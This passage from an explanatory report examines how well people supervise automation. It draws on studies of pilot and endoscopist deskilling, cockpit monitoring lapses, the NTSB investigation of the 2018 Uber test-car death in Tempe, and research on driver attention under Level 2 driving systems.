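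The study did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so it cannot show how much skill they lost. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which people stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but became much worse at remembering procedures.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve their navigation skills by following what the automation is doing. But the same correlation would appear if some pilots were less attentive that day, regardless of how closely they followed the automation on ordinary flights.

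These pilots belonged to the generation Bainbridge was describing. All had trained extensively in flying by hand and had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for pilots whose training puts less emphasis on manual flying.

### Endoscopists working without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors' performance without AI after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

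The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A commentary published with the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

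The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so the endoscopists may have found fewer because there were fewer to find. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the season, other changes in the patients or a trend already under way could still explain the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

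Even if the AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days without it. Three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that regular use of such tools can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them.

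A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The rate for less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

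For experienced endoscopists in Norway, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent therefore looks unlikely there, though a smaller one remains possible. The AI also did not help these endoscopists while it was on, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Neither study measured how well endoscopists catch growths that the AI misses, which is what a supervisor has to do. They also provide little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. This is the opposite of what Bainbridge's warning would predict, but the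 study covered only six endoscopists.

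## Airline cockpits: lapses in monitoring and a falling accident rate

Airline pilots routinely miss things they are supposed to check, yet airlines had only about one accident per 760,000 flights in 2025. Aviation therefore offers some of the best evidence both that trained supervisors lapse and that a system can become very safe despite those lapses.

Since the 1970s, airlines have given the two pilots different jobs. The "pilot flying" operates the controls or sets the autopilot, and the "pilot monitoring" watches the aircraft and the other pilot. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) traces this division to the crash of Eastern Air Lines 401 in 1972, whose crew were so absorbed by a faulty indicator light that they did not notice the aircraft descending towards the Florida Everglades. The pilot monitoring now has to make set call-outs, for example when the aircraft is about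 to reach its assigned altitude.

### What pilots look at

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. They wanted to know whether pilots keep track of the automation's mode, meaning what it is currently trying to do, such as hold a speed or follow a planned descent. Mumaw's slides *What's it doing now?* (2000) evidently describe the same experiment. The pilots flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles while controllers changed their runway, altitude and speed. Some of these changes caused the automation to leave the mode the pilot had selected. Three times, the experimenters also falsified the display that shows the active mode, to see whether the pilot would notice.

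The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to confirm that the automation had accepted the mode they selected, or to notice when it changed mode by itself. Some looked at the display but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

Watching speed and altitude is a reasonable strategy, because a wrong mode usually affects those readings eventually. But the error appears there later than on the mode display, and a pilot will notice it only by looking at the right reading.

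Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, both the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring looked less at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level and more at the navigation display. This makes the second pilot a weaker check on the first, because two pilots who neglect the same instrument will tend to miss the same failures.

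Few studies count missed autopilot failures directly. In the 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures (18 per cent) in which the autopilot silently stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 (2 per cent) in which it made the aircraft drift. A caution light reduced the misses. Real autopilots fail much more rarely than the one in this experiment, so pilots in service would probably miss a larger share of failures.

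### Missed checks on sixty flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 ordinary flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 departures, about 15 per flight, and 391 of them were lapses in monitoring. The most common lapse was failing to call out "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off, or calling it only after an automatic chime.

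Only 18 per cent of these deviations were corrected. Crews corrected 35 per cent of those in flying and managing the aircraft, but only 6 per cent of those in monitoring. The rate depended heavily on how obvious the consequences were. Crews caught 14 of 18 mistakes on the panel pilots use to instruct the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted cross-checks.

Usually nothing was wrong when a check was missed, so this does not mean that crews missed 82 per cent of failures. When nobody made the altitude call, the autopilot still levelled the aircraft at the right height. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 460 had no visible effect, 12 led to further mistakes and 44 left the aircraft in a state that somebody had to correct, such as a wrong speed.

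Some lapses were more serious. On 11 flights, the aircraft was not properly set up for landing by the required height, for instance because it was flying too fast. Eight of those crews continued past the last point where their airline's rules required them to abandon the landing. All eight corrected the problem before touching down, one of them only 200 feet above the ground.

Other studies found higher rates of correction, 36 per cent on observed flights and 63 per cent in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman think their rate is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations that other observers ignore. They estimate that crews deviated in well under 1 per cent of the cases where they could have. Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could check his judgement. The crews knew he was there, which if anything should have made them more careful.

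Dismukes and Berman cite a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finding that inadequate monitoring played a part in 84 per cent of major airline accidents attributed to crews over 12 years. That figure may overstate how much poor monitoring contributes to accidents, because a lapse that happens on most flights will also precede most accidents, whether or not it helped to cause them.

### Stray thoughts and missed call-outs

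In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots what they were thinking about while they flew a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots could let the computer manage the descent or work out parts of it themselves. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

Pilots who used more automation were planning ahead or thinking about other wider aspects of the flight in 56 per cent of answers, compared with 29 per cent at the lower level of automation. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were no more common with more automation, at 18 per cent of answers compared with 21 per cent. These unrelated thoughts made up 21 per cent of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the assigned altitudes and speeds, but 7 per cent when the pilot was about to miss one.

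This fits the idea that good results lead people to withdraw attention, however much of the work the machine does. But the pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the answers came from the lower level, so a real difference in daydreaming could have gone undetected.

In *Vigilance impossible*, 16 pilots monitored while a colleague flew. They missed 35 of 142 altitude call-outs (25 per cent), and only one pilot made every call. Accuracy did not fall during the watch, so the vigilance decrement does not explain the misses, although each watch lasted only about 16 minutes. Other duties explain more of the misses, since pilots made 82 per cent of the calls when they were free to monitor but 42 per cent when they were talking or operating equipment.

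Pilots also reported that their minds had wandered in 36 per cent of answers. During the arrival, when one altitude call follows another, pilots who reported a stray thought soon after a call was due had made 68 per cent of those calls, compared with 91 per cent for pilots whose minds were on the flight. During the final approach, pilots who reported stray thoughts had made more of their calls than the others. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots save their stray thoughts for the gaps between calls when there are any. If so, experienced supervisors choose fairly well when to let their minds wander, but miss things when the job leaves no safe time for it.

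Monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often when their colleague flew by hand as when the autopilot was on. Their role seemed to matter more. With the automation on, pilots reported stray thoughts in 21 per cent of answers when they were in charge of flying and 41 per cent when they were monitoring. (The paper also gives a count of 34 out of 102 for what should be the same monitoring condition, so the gap may be smaller.)

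### Two accidents, two different failures

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, and three passengers died. The NTSB's 2014 report found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The crew expected the automation to hold the speed, but it was in a mode that did not. The aircraft became dangerously slow, and the crew responded too late to climb away. Casner and Schooler point out that the flight carried four pilots and that a simple instrument in plain view showed the falling speed.

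Supervision failed here at its first step, which is noticing a problem. The automation had not broken down, and it gave the crew no early alarm. The pilots missed a change of mode, as the pilots in Sarter's research often did, and then missed its effect on the speed.

On Air France 447, the crew's failure came after they had taken over from the autopilot. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the French investigators' final report of 2012, the autopilot disconnected with a warning, and a pilot took the controls within seconds. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the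 autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

An earlier low-speed alarm might have saved Asiana 214, but another alarm would probably have done little for the crew of Air France 447, who could not make sense of the several they had.

### Accident rates by generation

The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). The rate was 1.32 accidents per million flights, down from 1.42 the year before. Eight of the accidents were fatal, about one for every 4.8 million flights. If all crews lapsed as often as those on Berman's flights, there would be about five million monitoring lapses for each accident.

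Airbus groups jets into four generations by technology. The third brought electronic displays, flight computers and better warnings of high ground. The fourth began with the Airbus A320 in 1988 and is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. These computers also provide flight envelope protection, which stops the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and none had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the previous ten years.

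The 91 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect of the technology. The fourth generation's rate over the last decade was zero, which would be a 100 per cent reduction, so the figure presumably covers each generation's whole time in service. Third-generation jets did a larger share of their flying in earlier years, when much else about aviation was also less safe. The figure also comes from Airbus and partly compares its aircraft with those of other manufacturers. Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, according to the company's *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*.

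### Did automation make flying safer?

Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* calls new technology a key reason for the long fall in the fatal accident rate. Engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the fall alone cannot show how much automation contributed.

Better engines can explain only part of the decline, because crews also flew fewer sound aircraft into mountains. Air traffic control is a stronger explanation, since controllers can warn a crew that is too low or off course. But controllers serve old and new jets alike, so their work cannot easily explain why one generation of jets has fewer accidents than another on the same routes in the same years. Training is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the airlines that buy the newest aircraft may also train their pilots best. Separating the effect of training from that of the aircraft would require accident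 rates for different generations flown by the same airlines.

Even so, the differences between types of accident suggest that some automation helped. Loss-of-control accidents fell in the generation of aircraft with envelope protection, and collisions with the ground fell after terrain warnings and navigation displays improved. Better training is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it would have had to reduce each type of accident just as the relevant technology arrived.

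But terrain warnings and envelope protection act as a check on the pilot, unlike the autopilot, which the pilot has to supervise. They can prevent an accident after both the autopilot and the crew have gone wrong, and they don't depend on anyone paying attention for hours. Their success is therefore weak evidence that people supervise reliable machines well. They also don't always work. Air France 447 was a fourth-generation aircraft, but its computers turned off the stall protection once the airspeed data became unreliable.

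It is also unclear whether monitoring has become worse. No one has counts like Berman's from 1960s cockpits, and the crew of Eastern 401 missed a slow descent as early as 1972. Aviation shows that a system can be very safe even when its supervisors miss many routine checks, but not that pilots now miss more failures than their predecessors did, or that uncaught failures rose and then fell as autopilots improved.

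### What a cockpit has that a car lacks

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has the same basic job as a pilot watching an autopilot, but without most of the support a pilot has.

Pilots' miss rate probably stays down mainly because they have more time to respond, so they catch some problems late instead of missing them. The eight crews who continued their poorly prepared landings all had time to put things right. In a car at 120 kilometres an hour, a lapse of the same length could easily end in a crash. Extra time helps less when the crew cannot work out what is wrong, as happened over the Atlantic in 2009.

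Pilots must also train in simulators, where instructors can stage failures that a pilot may never see in service, so pilots can experience a failure before they face a real one. Drivers need no such training to use a Level 2 system. However, training mainly protects the skills it covers. The Boeing pilots in the earlier study of skill retention flew well by hand, but many could not diagnose a faulty instrument.

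Having a second pilot provides limited protection. In Dismukes and Berman's data, the other pilot made 63 per cent of the corrections, but crews corrected so few deviations that this was only about 11 per cent of all deviations. Captains who were monitoring pointed out 28 per cent of the first officer's deviations, while first officers pointed out only 12 per cent of the captain's. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether the first officers had noticed less or were reluctant to speak. Still, most drivers do not have a second trained person with a duty to watch.

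Reporting systems help mainly by lowering the failure rate. Pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, and *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* used such reports to study lapses in monitoring. An airline can then change a procedure for all its crews. One of the three airlines in Berman's study rewrote an awkward approach checklist while the study was still under way. Reports also uncover failures that caused no harm. If those failures stayed hidden, the system would look more reliable than it is. A driver whose car nearly runs a stop sign, by contrast, has little reason to tell anyone and may not have noticed.

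## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

Like a pilot, the safety driver of a test car is trained and paid to watch, but has only seconds to correct a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

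The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. Investigators had the car's data and video of the operator, so they could compare the car's failure with the operator's.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
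| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
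| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

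### What Uber designed the car not to do

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second and did not alert the operator. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over.

After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to avoid Herzberg, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

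Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at about 8.4 metres per second squared. The software limited deceleration to 7, but police tests showed that the car could reach about 9 on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the impact speed.

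The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. With automatic braking, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

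Uber therefore relied on the operator to notice this kind of failure unaided. Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is only one example, but it fits the distinction between responding to a request and noticing that something is wrong.

### How Vasquez watched the road, and how Uber watched her

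Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB, she had completed this 11.2-mile route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never disciplined her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash,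 but the tablet's log shows no activity then.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people.

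Removing the second operator probably weakened supervision in three ways. The remaining operator had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet. No one else was there to notice a hazard. And Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, which is hard to do when each works alone.

A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber kept no record of how many checks it made, so no one can tell from the 18 cases how common phone use was among its operators.

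Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had grown complacent too. He thought it had dropped the second person partly because testing was going so well. If he is right, Uber did the opposite of what Koopman and Osyk advise for a car that is improving but still needs supervision.

### Was the car in the dangerous middle?

The Tempe crash looks like a case of what Koopman and Osyk call the valley of degraded supervision, where failures are too rare to hold a person's attention but too common to be safe. Uber's fleet had travelled this route about 50,000 times. If a failure this serious occurs once in 50,000 trips, an operator who makes 73 trips has about a 1 in 700 chance of encountering it. The car was also clearly not ready to drive unsupervised, since it could fail to recognise a person crossing the road.

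But nobody can place the car in the valley without knowing how often it failed, which the available record does not show. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the other two, the test car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. In the last, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

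The bollard crash is therefore the only clear case among the 37 in which neither the car nor the operator caught a failure, though needless braking could also have caused some of the 25 crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a test car. Even an exact count of such cases would measure only uncaught failures, not how often the cars failed. A low count could mean that the cars rarely failed dangerously, which would fit the valley, or equally that they failed often and operators caught nearly everything. The NTSB report does not say how often operators had to intervene to prevent a crash, which is the figure needed to decide between these explanations.

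The car may also have been in different regions for different kinds of failure. It alerted the operator when its software was disengaging, and Vasquez had experienced that on this trip. It gave no useful warning when it failed to predict a pedestrian's path. Operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, so they may have seen the car handle many of them well and relaxed about that task, as Koopman expects drivers to do.

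One crash also cannot show why Vasquez was not watching. Her account started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the watch, as it does in the vigilance decrement. Landsberg attributes her inattention to her 73 successful trips, and Vasquez may have decided from that experience that the car needed little watching. But she might also have used her phone in a much less reliable car.

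Footage of many operators, from periods when the software was better and worse, could have helped distinguish between these explanations. The crash in Tempe does show that training, a clear rule and a camera in the car do not guarantee that a supervisor watches the road.

### Could an attentive operator have saved Herzberg?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Marc Green disagrees in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit her, and that very few supervisors of a highly reliable car would have avoided her even if they had been looking at the road.

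The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg. It needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, so an operator who first looked for her then had about 2.7 seconds to hit the brakes. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the full stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, but a braking car would have taken longer to reach her. An operator who needed 2.72 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection of takeover studies, would have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed. One who needed a second longer would have started braking about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to slow the car much.

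This calculation assumes that Herzberg was visible as soon as the road straightened. On the car's video she appears only about two seconds before impact, which would have left 0.8 seconds to brake in time. However, investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. A police officer driving towards a similarly dressed colleague saw the colleague from 637 feet (194 metres) before the point of impact, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

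An attentive operator would therefore probably have made the collision less severe, but might not have avoided it. That is enough to support the NTSB's conclusion, which covers both avoiding the collision and reducing its severity, and makes Green's claim that looking away "had no effect on the outcome" hard to defend.

### Who was responsible?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

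Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but thinks its conclusion contradicts it. The NTSB itself wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that Uber had done too little about this. If Vasquez's inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber gave her, Green argues, Uber caused it. He suspects that investigators name the person nearest to the accident out of habit, and cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations in which 26 named a human cause. Uber had far more time and money than Vasquez to prevent the death. (He also assigns much of the cause to Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass.)

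Green, like Moray and Inagaki, also objects to the word "complacency". He argues that it adds nothing to the observable facts that Vasquez supervised a reliable car for 73 laps and then missed a failure. Calling her complacent places the fault in her mind and makes the word look like an explanation.

His case against Uber is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that Vasquez's looking away made no difference. If an attentive operator could not have helped, neither Uber's failure to keep Vasquez attentive nor its removal of the second operator contributed much to the death. Uber's responsibility would then rest mainly on its software and its decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

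Vasquez's share of the responsibility also depends on more than whether the inattention was predictable. Perhaps nobody could watch closely for 73 laps, but letting one's mind drift is different from starting a television show before setting off. Uber could have foreseen both, but only starting the show broke a rule that the operator knew.

The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It addressed its recommendations in this case to Uber, the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and none to operators, which suggests it agreed with Green about who could prevent the next crash. Still, a reader who sees only the probable cause will likely blame Vasquez, as Green fears.

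Prosecutors also held Vasquez responsible. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed in December, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had changed both the car and the supervision:

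- The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- The car braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even if it could only soften the impact.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes stayed on.
- Two people rode in each car, and the one in the driver's seat worked at most four hours per shift.
- A camera system sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

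In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Before the crash, Uber could have done much both to make the car fail less often and to help its operators catch more of the failures, since its cars already had cameras and Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and had carried a second person until a few months earlier.

Other developers' practice changed less evenly. In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued voluntary guidance, which officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced. The guidance asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. By November 2019, all the companies testing in Pennsylvania used two people. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, so companies there could still legally test a car with one operator, as Uber had done.

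## What drivers do while a Level 2 system drives

A driver using a Level 2 system has much the same job as Vasquez had, usually without the training or the camera. Crashes are too rare to show how well most drivers supervise the system, so researchers record where drivers look and what they do with their hands.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means the measure was higher with the automation on.

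| | Samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as texting or eating | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

The result for gaze is the firmest, because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results for workload and side tasks but not in the one for gaze. Some of the extra glances may be part of supervising the automation, since the largest increase was in glances at the instrument panel, where a driver can check whether the automation is still on. But drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors.

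The increase in side tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples, and the small increase on real roads could be due to chance. In studies where an experimenter rode in the car, drivers probably behaved better than they would have alone. Vasta and Biondi write that this was the case in all but one of the studies, but that can't be right for trials that recorded drivers for weeks or up to a year.

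The finding that workload did not fall when the car took over the steering partly reflects differences in how studies measured it. People rated manual driving as more demanding than automated driving when they had a side task in both modes, but not when they had none. When asked to respond to occasional signals, they were slightly slower with the automation on. That could mean supervising was harder than driving, or that it was so undemanding that they became less alert.

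Drivers' prior experience also explains some of the disagreement between studies. In a road test by Naujoks and colleagues, only drivers who had used such systems before did more side tasks with the automation on. Stapel and colleagues found that only experienced users rated supervising as easier than driving. An hour-long study of new users would miss a change that takes weeks to develop.

### A month with a Volvo

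Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) looked for such a change in *Rinse and repeat*, a joint study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. They lent 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded what drivers did on motorways and similar roads, with and without Pilot Assist.

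The Volvo dealer updated the software twice during the study, which the researchers had not planned for. The first update kept the automatic steering on more continuously, for example through curves and tunnels. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan and colleagues therefore split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

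| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Original | Steering update | Steering and warning updates |
| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
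| Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously, doing fewer side tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their side tasks with Pilot Assist had more than tripled and exceeded their level in manual driving. Group C did about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it from the start.

The evidence from groups A and B for this apparent growth in complacency is weak. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so the 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks, and one or two long meals could account for much of it. In group A, the increase in side tasks as a whole was not statistically significant.

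The increase may also partly reflect who was still using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. If cautious drivers drop out, the average for the remaining use rises even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Group C's figures come from 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist and include a lot of time spent holding a phone. Across all their driving, these drivers held a phone 9 per cent of the time but manipulated it only 0.5 per cent of the time. A driver holding a phone may still be watching the road, although having to put it down would slow a takeover.

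Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they did so mostly in light traffic, when they would have felt free to eat anyway, the automation did not cause all of the difference. Researchers could remove this problem by telling drivers when to use the system, but the trial would no longer show what drivers do by choice.

McDonnell and colleagues found a different change with experience when they tested drivers before and after six weeks with a Level 2 car, according to Reagan and colleagues. After the six weeks, supervising the system took more mental effort than driving manually. Supervising had become easier than on the first test drive, but only on the simpler of two motorways.

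### Learning the timing of the warnings

Most Level 2 cars issue a warning when the driver seems inattentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot system relied on a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it issued a series of warnings:

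1. A light flashed silently on the central screen, with a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly.
2. If the driver had not responded after about 15 seconds, and sometimes sooner, the car added a tone.
3. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 warnings. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of warnings that ended at the silent stage rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. The rate of warnings that escalated beyond that stage fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned to respond before a warning escalated, but not to avoid triggering one.

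Mueller and colleagues compared drivers' behavior in the first and fourth weeks, from ten seconds before each silent warning to ten seconds after it ended. The share of this time that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares they spent on activities unrelated to driving and on looking away from both the road and the screen each rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

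In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that drivers who learn from the system that nudging the wheel counts as paying attention will simply nudge the wheel.

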